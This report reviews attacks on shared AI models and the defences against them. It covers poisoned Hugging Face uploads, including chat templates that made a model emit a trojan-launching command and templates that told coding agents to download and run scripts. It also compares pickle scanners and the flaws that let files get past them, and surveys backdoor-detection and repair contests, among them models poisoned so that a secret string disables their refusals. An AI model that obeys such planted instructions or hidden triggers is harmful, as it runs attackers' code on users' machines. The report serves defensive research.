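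Two of the five files carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker uploaded them on 22 and 24 November but did not change their chat templates until the 26th. The new templates made the model begin each answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that anyone who downloaded a file before the 26th had the program but not the template that produced this command. A check on the day of upload would have found a normal template.

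The other three models had templates containing instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total, and all were still online. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of victims is unknown and could be much smaller. Düzgün warned that antivirus engines could not detect the Windows program in one of the two files because the attacker had compressed it.

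In another attack that week, on 24 November, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds later, the theft program ran on the agent's own machine. The data it stole and posted to Hugging Face included the agent's access key for the language model it was using. ThreatRoundup reported that Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day and that JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of a real victim.

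Hugging Face usually acts within a day or two of learning about a malicious model. Outsiders discovered every case described here, which suggests that detection is the slower part. But these cases are a biased sample, because security companies publish their own discoveries, and a model that Hugging Face quietly removed would be unlikely to be included.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in the weights?

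None of these incidents involved a backdoor in the weights. Security companies often use "backdoor" for any secret means of access to a computer. For example, the "silent backdoor" in the title of JFrog's 2024 report was a reverse shell. There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone planting a backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model.

The lack of reported backdoors in model weights on public hubs is weak evidence that none exist. The hub-wide scans looked for suspicious code, chat templates and leftover data, and nobody has published a comparable search of the weights themselves. If a search did find trigger-like behaviour, investigators would still have to rule out ordinary training as the cause.

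The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In November, the US security company CrowdStrike published tests in which it gave the model coding tasks and added details that were irrelevant to the code but that the Chinese government would consider politically sensitive. Without such details, 19% of the model's programs had severe security flaws. When the instructions said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

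The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases. CrowdStrike ran the published weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the refusals.

Politically sensitive words made code less secure, as a backdoor trigger might, but far less reliably than Khilar's planted backdoors, which worked almost every time. The increase in insecure code was only about eight percentage points, and nearly three quarters of the programs for Tibet had no severe flaw. An attacker who wanted insecure code would have little use for such an unreliable trigger, although a weak effect would be harder to notice.

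CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow the government's political line, and training a model to do this could teach it to associate certain names with something bad. That association might then affect unrelated work such as programming, a kind of spillover that researchers have seen in other models and call emergent misalignment. The refusals fit this explanation well, since a saboteur would want the model to accept the job. But CrowdStrike tested only the model's behavior, so its results can't establish the cause.

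Some US politicians already treat Chinese models as a security risk. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. It gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years, and they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The examples are evidence that companies depend on these models, which would make a backdoor hard to deal with if somebody found one, but not that any of the models has one.

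## Controlled tests of file scanners

A scan of a public hub can show how many false alarms a scanner raises, but not how many malicious files it misses, because nobody knows how many the hub contains. A controlled test can measure both because it uses files already labelled malicious or harmless.

### The PickleBall comparison

To evaluate PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models. For the harmless set, they first reviewed 400 popular models whose instructions told users to load them with a particular library. They identified 16 libraries that define their own kinds of model object, then collected models with at least 100 downloads a month for each library. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face. The other two were the test files the team had built to get past scanners.

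The team gave every file to ModelScan, which uses a denylist, and to ModelTracer, which records system calls. They also tried to load the files with PickleBall and PyTorch's weights-only mode. For these two loaders, a false positive is a harmless model that does not work.

| Tool | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
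| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only mode | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The loaders stopped every attack but left many harmless models unusable. A user can ignore a false alarm from ModelScan and load the model anyway, but can't use a model that the loader refuses. That gives people a reason to turn the protection off, as flair's developers did.

The weights-only mode loaded every model from twelve libraries but none of the 95 from the other four, which were flair, PyAnnote (for speech) and two versions of YOLO (for finding objects in images). PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95, but failed on two speech models that the weights-only mode could load. Most of PickleBall's failures were on 44 YOLO models whose files referred to parts of the library by inconsistent names, which did not match the names on PickleBall's list.

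ModelScan missed nine files. Five used functions that were not on its denylist. Three brought in further content only at run time, so a scanner that never runs the file could not identify that content. ModelScan stopped reading the ninth file too early. Kellas and colleagues consider the first two problems fundamental to checking a file against a denylist without running it. The third is a programming mistake, and loading that file in the ordinary way would not have run its payload.

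Ali and Case repeated the test on the same 336 files in 2026. ModelScan's counts had not changed. Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, missed five malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. Ali and Case attributed both tools' false alarms to getattr, the common Python function that had also caused many false alarms on the Hub.

They also examined what the supposedly malicious files did and found that one contained no payload. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *DITTO* after inspecting the file and running it in isolation. ModelScan was therefore right to pass it, and its corrected score is eight misses among 83 files.

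Another 16 of the "malicious" files only printed text. ModelShield, which checks for harmful actions, did not flag them, and they make up a large part of its 37 misses. ModelTracer would not have flagged them either, because printing involves none of the four actions it monitors. Whether these count as failures depends on what the user wants from a scanner. The files did no harm, but they used functions that could have run almost any code on the user's computer.

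### What these rates mean on a hub

Suppose that one file in 10,000 is malicious, which is close to the rate that Zhao and colleagues found on Hugging Face. A million files would then include 100 malicious ones. At the rates in the table, ModelScan would catch about 89 of them and raise about 63,500 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real would be

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{75}{84}}{100 \times \frac{75}{84} + 999{,}900 \times \frac{16}{252}} \approx 0.14\% ,$$

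or about one in 700. If each alarm took five minutes to check, one person working full time would need more than two and a half years.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, which is far too low to measure with a test on 252 harmless files. ModelTracer raised no false alarms in the test, but a tool with a 1.2% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. On the imaginary hub, that rate would mean 12,000 false alarms. To be reasonably confident that a tool had reached 0.009%, a tester would need to run it on about 34,000 harmless files without a false alarm.

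A loader's refusals would be even more numerous, though nobody has to investigate them. At the test's rates, the weights-only mode would refuse about 377,000 harmless files in the million, and PickleBall would refuse about 202,000.

Ali and Case's scan of 10,000 real models provides a rough check on this example. Given ModelScan's error rates, about one alarm in 90 in that collection would be genuine, close to the one in 70 they found. The agreement is partly luck, because their alarms came from four scanners combined, but it suggests that the example is plausible.

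### Why the rates change from test to test

We cannot estimate a hub's false alarm rate from the 252 harmless files, because Kellas and colleagues did not choose them at random. They looked for libraries that add their own objects to a model, since PickleBall is designed to handle such models, and a strict loader tends to reject these objects. In their separate survey of popular repositories with only pickle files, about 15% contained a model that the weights-only mode would reject, compared with 38% of the files in the test.

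The mix of libraries also affects the false positive rates. The newer YOLO library supplied 51 of the 252 files. Without those files, the rate would fall to 22% for the weights-only mode and to 7.5% for PickleBall.

Later tests gave very different results for the same scanners. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) used the PickleBall collection and 648 harmless files they had gathered from Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless files. The table shows the share of harmless files each scanner flagged.

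| Test | Picklescan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, PickleBall files | 6.3% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files | 7.5% | 100% | 43% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own files | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 4.9% | 99.5% |

Some of this variation comes from how the samples were chosen. Qin and colleagues took 685 of their files from repositories where Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and another 21 because Hugging Face had marked them "unsafe". All 21 were harmless. A collection like this probably contains a larger share of unusual files than the Hub as a whole.

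Ohayon and colleagues reported that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the PickleBall collection, but two other teams reported that it flagged 16 of them. The three teams tested nearly the same files, so the difference must come from how they ran the tool or interpreted its output, not from the samples.

Fickling's results probably differed between tests because the settings differed. It did well in Trail of Bits' benchmark because of its large allowlist for machine learning, which users have to switch on. Qin and colleagues attributed the false alarms in their test to the default allowlist, which permits only a few of Python's built-in functions. Trail of Bits' test, in which Fickling caught every malicious file, was also fairly easy, because the company's staff had made those files by inserting payloads into the clean ones. In Ali and Case's test, Fickling could not read PyTorch's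 archive files and detected only two of the 84 malicious files.

A scanner's error rates can also leave out files that it failed to read. ModelScan gave a verdict on only 833 of the 1,051 files in Qin and colleagues' full collection. It passed seven of the 83 malicious files it could read as safe, a miss rate of 8.4%, but that rate excludes nine more malicious files that got no verdict.

Users cannot always tell a file that scanners could not read from one they found clean. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners on the Hugging Face Hub with files made for the purpose. Two malicious files were in the format of Skops, a library for sharing simple machine-learning models. None of the scanners supported that format, but the Hub labelled both files "Safe".

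The same test produced false alarms because the Hub shows the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. The Hub labelled harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer "Unsafe" because JFrog's scanner had done so, although JFrog had criticised other scanners for this mistake.

On the Hugging Face Hub, the alarm rate depends on which warnings are counted. Qin and colleagues looked up 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The Hub had labeled 21 of them (0.24%) "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution", a milder warning. Counting both labels raises the rate to 34%.

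Detection rates vary just as much. In spring 2026 ModelShield found 41 malicious models among new uploads to Hugging Face. Ali and Case reported that ModelScan detected 29% of these and picklescan 56%, although the two tools had caught 89% and 94% of the malicious PickleBall files. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield caught. The PickleBall files were also older, so the scanners' makers had more time to add the functions those files use to their lists.

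Newer tools examine more than the names of a file's functions. Ohayon and colleagues trained a classifier on how often each pickle instruction appears in a file. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless files when the test files came from the same collection as the training files. It wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless PickleBall files, which it had not trained on.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the file uses the suspicious functions for an ordinary purpose. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about seven of 959 harmless ones, but it took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took a fraction of a second. With one substitute language model, DITTO made no mistakes, but with another it missed 24 malicious files, which were obvious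 demonstrations that did no real harm. An attacker could try to mislead the language model with text placed in the file. DITTO's makers tried this once and failed, but one attempt is too little testing to show whether DITTO can reliably resist such attacks.

### Flaws in the scanners

Security advisories show that researchers have continued to find ways past picklescan since the PickleBall test. Sonatype, a software security company, reported four flaws in 2025, which picklescan's maintainer had fixed by version 0.0.23. Another flaw, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* traces to a counting mistake in the code, let a malicious file past picklescan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner. Picklescan 0.0.27 fixed it in August 2025.

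Picklescan received more fixes that autumn and winter. A flaw that stack.watch dates to 17 September 2025 affected versions up to 0.0.30. OSV's *GHSA-3329-ghmp-jmv5* (2025) describes a high-severity flaw that version 0.0.33 fixed on 26 December. According to Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities*, version 0.0.30 had 12 known high-severity flaws, version 0.0.33 had three, and version 1.0.0, released on 9 January 2026, had none.

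Picklescan 1.0.0 went less than a month without a reported flaw. GitLab published *picklescan missing detection by simple obfuscation of a `builtins.eval` call* (2026) on 2 February, and version 1.0.1 fixed the problem. On 18 February, GitLab published another advisory for a medium-severity flaw, which version 1.0.3 fixed.

Corgea's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist* reports that the denylist in picklescan 1.0.3 still omitted at least seven Python standard library modules that can run commands or code, so the scanner reported files as clean even when they used these modules. The advisory rates the flaw as critical (9.8 out of 10) and lists Hugging Face among the affected services.

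Version 1.0.4 fixed at least two more flaws, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* and AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*. The OSV advisory suggests treating unknown functions as dangerous by default, or replacing the denylist with an allowlist. Ali and Case tested version 1.0.4, so its five misses occurred with all these fixes in place.

The number of advisories is a poor guide to which scanner is worst. Picklescan is open source and Hugging Face relies on it, so researchers can read its code and have good reason to. A company that finds a flaw in its own private scanner may fix it without telling anyone. The dates can also mislead, since stack.watch lists one of the flaws that Picklescan 0.0.33 fixed in December 2025 under June 2026.

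Some developers have tried to keep their scanners from stopping too early. Cisco tested its own scanner on odd pickle files it had generated, and some made the scanner crash. Its engineers changed the scanner to continue after unexpected input and offered the test tool to the makers of open-source scanners. The PyPI page for *modelaudit-picklescan* describes a scanner that does not mark a file as clean if it could not finish reading it. This may produce more warnings about damaged but harmless files, but users will know that the check was incomplete.

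### Scanners as one layer of protection

Scanner makers reply that a scanner is only one layer of protection. Ali and Case recommend using ModelShield together with scanners that do not run the file, because those can find payloads that stay inactive during a test run. Trail of Bits makes Fickling but still advises avoiding pickle if possible.

A second scanner helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two scanners each missed 10% of malicious files independently, only 1% would get past both. But picklescan and ModelScan both work from denylists, and the counting mistake affected both. Adding scanners also adds false alarms if any one warning is enough to flag a file.

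The order of the layers also matters. A user might try the weights-only mode first and, if it refuses a model, run ModelScan and load the model without restrictions if there is no warning. In the PickleBall test, the weights-only mode would refuse all 84 malicious files, but ModelScan would then pass nine of them, so the user would be no safer from the malicious files than with ModelScan alone. Requiring both tools to approve a model would stop all 84, but at least 95 harmless models would still not load.

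The loaders' perfect record also calls for some caution, because none of the malicious files was designed to defeat an allowlist. The test therefore could not show whether permitted functions could be combined to cause harm.

Earlier researchers found ways around allowlists in hand-written pickle loaders outside machine learning. Kellas and colleagues report that this works much less well against careful designs such as PickleBall and the weights-only mode, where an attacker has to go through the permitted functions by hand. Qin and colleagues know of attacks that chain supposedly safe functions, but of none that uses only functions on PyTorch's list. PickleBall permitted calls to between 61 and 64 functions for each library, which is few enough for a person to read through, but those functions can be combined in far more ways. Kellas and colleagues want future research to find a way to identify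 automatically which permitted functions an attacker could misuse.

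## Blind competitions in backdoor detection

Researchers test backdoor detectors on models they have trained themselves, because they can't check a detector's verdict by reading a model's weights the way they can check a file scanner's verdict by reading the file's code. But a team that plants its own backdoors may unintentionally tune its detector to them. In a blind competition, the organisers train clean and backdoored models, record which are which, and run the entrants' detectors on models that the entrants have never seen.

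### How TrojAI tested detectors

The most detailed record of such testing comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in February 2019 and extended it in 2022. The agency hired research teams to build detectors, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained the models and ran the tests. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models over the whole programme, from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with nine billion weights.

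Each round had three sets of models. The organisers published the training set with its labels so that teams could build and tune their detectors. They kept the test set on isolated machines, where a team could have a new version of its detector scored about every 12 hours. With that many attempts, a team might raise its test score by trial and error without getting better at finding backdoors, so the organisers held back a third set, the holdout, to check for this.

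Teams submitted finished programs, which ran without internet access. IARPA wanted automatic detectors, so it withheld the test models. Sending them out would have been easier, but people could then have studied them by hand.

The first rounds used pictures of traffic signs, with a coloured polygon on the sign as the trigger. Later triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, or only on one kind of sign. Some were filters that tinted the whole picture, which made detection harder for methods that search for a small patch. The organisers also trained models on polygons that had no effect, so that a model would learn the particular trigger rather than react to every polygon.

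Language models unexpectedly revealed their own triggers. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words when it saw only "mercury", which made the backdoor very easy to find. In a later round, the organisers still used fixed words or phrases as triggers but replaced the fixed responses with subtler changes to the model's answers. In one case, the model answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product.

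The difficulty also depended on whether the models were trained from scratch or fine-tuned. If every model in a round starts from the same public model, a detector can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could to prevent this, but training language models from scratch would have cost too much.

The training sets shrank over time. The first round provided 1,000 labelled models, while the two language-model detection rounds provided only 11 or 12. In some late rounds, teams got one clean model and one backdoored model. This was closer to the position of someone who downloads a single model from a hub.

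The change of metric is easier to understand with numbers. For each model, a detector gives a probability $p$ that the model has a backdoor. Cross-entropy, the original metric, is the average over all models of

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the model has a backdoor} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it is clean} \end{cases}$$

so lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. Suppose a detector judges ten models with 99% confidence and gets nine right. Its loss is 0.47, nearly all of it from the one mistake. If it reports 90% confidence instead, the loss falls to 0.33, although every verdict is the same. In one malware round, a detector based on weight analysis had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. AUC removed the reward for this kind of adjustment.

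### Overfitting, transfer and ensembles

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training models rather than general signs of a backdoor. In the image round of February 2021, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. Reese and colleagues examined three teams' submissions in that round and found no sign that test scores were much better than holdout scores, so the teams had probably not fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts.

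Detectors that did well on hidden models from their own round did not necessarily work on other models. Reese and colleagues ran detectors from three successive image rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detector from the middle round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models, so experience helped. The failures are more worrying because all three rounds involved traffic signs.

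No equivalent test was run between images and text, because a detector built for image models cannot run on a language model. The finding that techniques often fail to transfer between domains is based on the teams' experience of reworking their methods for each one. A separate analysis found that many detectors still worked after a change of architecture or dataset but were extremely sensitive to other choices a real attacker could make, such as the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger.

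Combining detectors is one possible remedy. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, says that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Reese and colleagues tried two ways of combining the best detectors from each of the first nine rounds. One was a weighted sum that can give some detectors no weight, and the other used a support vector machine, a more flexible method. They fitted the combinations to results from the test models, so the table shows cross-entropy on the holdout models, where the comparison is fair.

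| Round | Task | Best single detector | Weighted sum | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | Images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
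| 8 | Answering questions | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Several text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

The weighted sum beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. Two of the combinations' scores were worse than the score from always answering 0.5. The theorem's assumption of independence does not hold here, because the average correlation between two detectors' answers within a round was between 0.68 and 0.87, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

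Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. In a follow-up on round 3, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams reached a cross-entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models, and five of those detectors did almost as well. Combinations of one team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23. The ordering was the same in round 6, but the differences were smaller.

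TrojAI mostly tested backdoors that worked nearly every time, but an attacker who can try a trigger often, or on many users, might accept a less reliable one. Reese and colleagues tested whether weak backdoors escape detection, using models that the organisers had left out because their triggers were too unreliable. For models that answer questions about a text, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For large language models, four detectors had achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0 in a round that required an attack success rate above 95%. On 12 models with weaker triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. The original test set also had only 12 models, so the perfect scores were not very strong evidence.

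### Clean models that look backdoored

In TrojAI's first twelve rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean test models, or about 7%, were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5.

These models often had more adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool) than other clean models. In round 5, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 used in that round. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

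The detectors may have found natural trojans, which are real, trigger-like weaknesses that a model picks up in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" suggests that somebody intended it. They give the example of a program that sorts aerial photographs by type of building. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the program may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that discovered this could disguise its base by building a pitch there.

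To measure how strong such weaknesses are, Reese and colleagues searched for patches that would make each image model from round 11 misread a sign. Large patches often worked on clean and backdoored models alike, partly because they covered so much of the sign. Patches as small as the planted triggers were much less reliable. On backdoored models, some small patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, but many of these reproduced the planted trigger's effect. Apart from patches that did so, no small patch passed 80% on any model, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

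Reese and colleagues concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural triggers had not distorted TrojAI's scores. This seems right for round 11. But only one of that round's 108 clean models was misclassified by half the detectors, so the experiment is weak evidence about round 5, where 36 of 252 were.

There is much less evidence about language models. A model trained on biased or misleading text may respond badly to certain phrasing, which then acts as a trigger that nobody chose. DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code in response to politically sensitive words, which could be an example. Reese and colleagues found very few earlier studies of the subject, and their own experiments measured models' attention to planted triggers, not how common natural ones are.

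Natural trojans make the question "is this model backdoored?" partly ambiguous. It can mean either that somebody planted a hidden behaviour or that the model has one that somebody could exploit. Competition organisers use the first meaning because they have records of which models they backdoored, but a detector can examine only the model. If an attacker and an accident produced identical weights, the organisers would label one model backdoored and the other clean, and no detector could get both right. Some false positives in a contest could therefore be useful warnings to anyone deploying the model, though not grounds for accusing the uploader.

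### Repairing a model

Late in the programme, TrojAI also asked teams to remove backdoors. A repair that ruins the model is useless, so the organisers scored each one by its Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 100% to 20% and accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, replaced accuracy. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, a team's program received the model during the repair but not the test data.

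The best score in the language-model round was about 0.52, but this overstates how well the method worked because the organisers set the first factor to 1 for clean models. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. An entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.455. After the best repair, the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average.

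### Other contests

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran in 2022 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes the three tracks of the 2022 challenge, in which entrants could detect backdoored image models, analyse the backdoors, or plant hard-to-detect backdoors of their own. The analysis track attracted less interest than the other two. Even the detection track had at most 18 teams, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026).

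Detection entrants in 2022 had a lot of help, because each of the four image tasks used a single architecture and came with 250 labelled training models, half of them backdoored. The organisers later released the test models but not their labels. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) therefore had to test its method on held-out training models, so its scores are not directly comparable with the contest's results.

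The 2023 challenge gave entrants a language model with 1,000 planted triggers and told them the targets. They had to find the triggers. The organisers measured how often a proposed trigger produced its target, and also recall, which here meant how closely the proposals matched the wording of the real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an entrant's results:

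| Method | Recall | Target produced |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences resembling the training triggers | 0.14 | not given |
| Three baseline methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 3% to 6% |
| Entrant's best run | 0.167 | 98.7% |

Many teams could make the model produce the target output almost every time, but the best recall was only slightly above that of random sentences. A language model has so many possible inputs that a search can usually find one that produces a given output, even if nobody planted it. Finding such an input is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), also written by entrants, questions whether anyone can recover planted triggers from the targets alone, and suggests that the organisers may have made the triggers easier to find than necessary.

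In 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, hosted a contest on language models that normally refuse harmful requests. The organisers had tampered with the human feedback used to train the models, so that adding a secret string to any prompt would switch off the refusals. *Competition Report* (2024) compares the string to a universal "sudo" command, which gives a computer user full control. Entrants had to find the strings. Reese and colleagues later examined one of these models. It declined to help rob a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the request ended with the secret string. The target behaviour is harder to define than a fixed sentence, because any harmful answer counts.

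Another contest at SaTML that year tested whether people could recognise a recovered trigger. Entrants reconstructed triggers from an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each reconstruction from eight options. Using the second-place entry's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Most other entries also did poorly on textures.

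In 2025, the European Space Agency and two Polish partners held a competition in a new field, using models that forecast time series for space operations. Entrants had to reconstruct the triggers, and the organisers judged the quality of the reconstructions, which the 2022 challenge had not done.

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), again at SaTML, returned to the task of repairing backdoored models. Its organisers withheld the training data, the details of the backdoors and any clean reference model, according to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. Each language model had been poisoned in a different, undisclosed way, and a repair had to finish within 24 hours on one graphics processor. The winning team, AIST_ICT, averaged 90.98 out of 100 over six tasks. It scored above 90 on five of them but only 76 on the second multilingual task, where the runner-up scored 68.

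That score is far higher than TrojAI's 0.52, but the two scales differ. Anti-BAD multiplied a score for usefulness by a score for removing the backdoor, then took the square root (the geometric mean). Two scores of 0.8 would therefore give 0.8, whereas Fidelity, which only multiplies them, would give 0.64. Four of Anti-BAD's six tasks were also classification, where a model chooses from a short list of answers. The result is encouraging because entrants had so little information, but it does not show how much repair methods have improved since 2024.

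The trading firm Jane Street ran a challenge with three language models, each with a hidden trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies them as versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The entrant who wrote that account made no progress by trying prompts and studying the models' activity, then solved some of the models with methods that used their internals more directly. One person's partial success is weak evidence, but it involved models about 75 times as large as the largest in TrojAI.

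### What the organisers cannot supply

Competitions include only backdoors that the organisers thought of and could produce in quantity. That process can leave clues that a more careful attacker would avoid, as the thermometer trigger shows. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that most research backdoors come from cheap fine-tuning and link one exact phrase to one exact behaviour, and that nobody is likely to put a model altered so crudely into production. A holdout set does not protect against this problem, because its models come from the same process as the training models.

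TrojAI's rounds, like the PickleBall test of file scanners, had too few clean examples to measure the low false positive rates that a hub needs. TrojAI's largest test set had 252 clean models.

The order of events also favours the detector. In TrojAI, the organisers planted the backdoors first, and the teams then had weeks or months to improve their detectors against them. No attacker got to study the winning detector and try again. The 2022 track for hard-to-detect backdoors came closer to this, since its entrants had a reason to evade detection. On a public hub, attackers can adapt their backdoors to existing detectors, just as they can adapt payloads to file scanners.

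## Experiments with detectors that read the weights

TrojAI's teams relied mainly on two detection methods. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that acts as a trigger. Weight analysis uses only the numbers in the file and never runs the suspect model. It is usually much faster, and it can work on models for pictures, text or other data. Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis works best on small models, when the person scanning has other models to compare with.

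### From weights to a score

Nobody can recognise a backdoor by looking at individual weights, so most detectors begin by summarising them. One TrojAI team's program went through each model layer by layer and calculated features such as these:

- Simple statistics, including the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights spread around the average.
- Norms, which measure the overall size of a layer's weights. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of their squares.
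- Singular values. A layer's weights form a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches the input along different directions. If a few are much larger than the rest, most of the layer's effect runs along a few directions.

The team then trained a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored, so it could learn which combinations of features go with a backdoor. To scan a new model, the program calculates the same features, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor.

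*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* found that backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI's round 11 did not have larger weights than clean ones, even though a small trigger has to override everything else in the input. The average norms of the two groups overlapped so much that a cutoff did no better than guessing. Yet a classifier that received the norm of each layer separately correctly classified 64% of the models it had not seen. Nobody has a good explanation of why the norms contain some information about the backdoor.

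With the full set of features, the results were much better in most rounds:

| Round | What the models did | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Recognised malware | 0.99 |
| 13 | Found objects in images | 0.75 |
| 14 | Acted in a simulated world | 0.99 |
| 15 | Processed text | 0.95 |
| 16 | Acted in a simulated world | 0.95 |
| 17 | Recognised malware | 0.99 |
| 18 | Recognised malware | 0.72 |

Evaluating all the models in a round took less than an hour, except in round 13, where the program calculated many more features and took 34 hours. Scores varied widely even among the three malware rounds.

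Another team gave its classifier individual weights instead of summaries. Since a model can have tens of millions of weights, the program first selected the 1,000 whose values best separated the clean training models from the backdoored ones. This detector had an AUC of at least 0.96 in four of six rounds and 0.89 in a fifth, but only 0.52 in round 13. A shortage of training models cannot fully explain the low score, because the detector scored 0.97 in round 15 with about as many. Another detector reached 0.93 in round 13, so those backdoors were detectable.

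Both detectors need labelled examples that resemble the suspect model, and the one that reads individual weights needs examples with the same architecture. Someone who downloads an unusual model from a hub would have to train dozens of similar models, half of them with backdoors, and guess what kind of backdoor an attacker would choose. Reese and colleagues list this requirement as one of the main drawbacks of weight analysis, because a classifier trained on an unrepresentative set may overfit.

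### Why the order of the neurons matters

Comparing individual weights across models is also difficult because neurons within a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, which multiply their input by 2 and by 5, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 3 and by 1 before adding them. If the neurons swap places, along with their connections, the first layer's weights become 5 and 2 and the next layer's become 1 and 3, but the network's output stays the same. A layer of 100 neurons has about $9 \times 10^{157}$ equivalent orders, and training from random weights is equally likely to arrive at any of them. The seventeenth weight in one model may therefore not correspond to the seventeenth weight in another.

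A simple remedy is to sort each layer's weights from smallest to largest. Both versions of the small network then give the same lists, and the detector can compare the largest weight in one model with the largest in another. However, sorting discards the information about which weights belong to the same neuron. The table shows how sorting changed the AUC of the detector that uses individual weights.

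| Models | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.0 |
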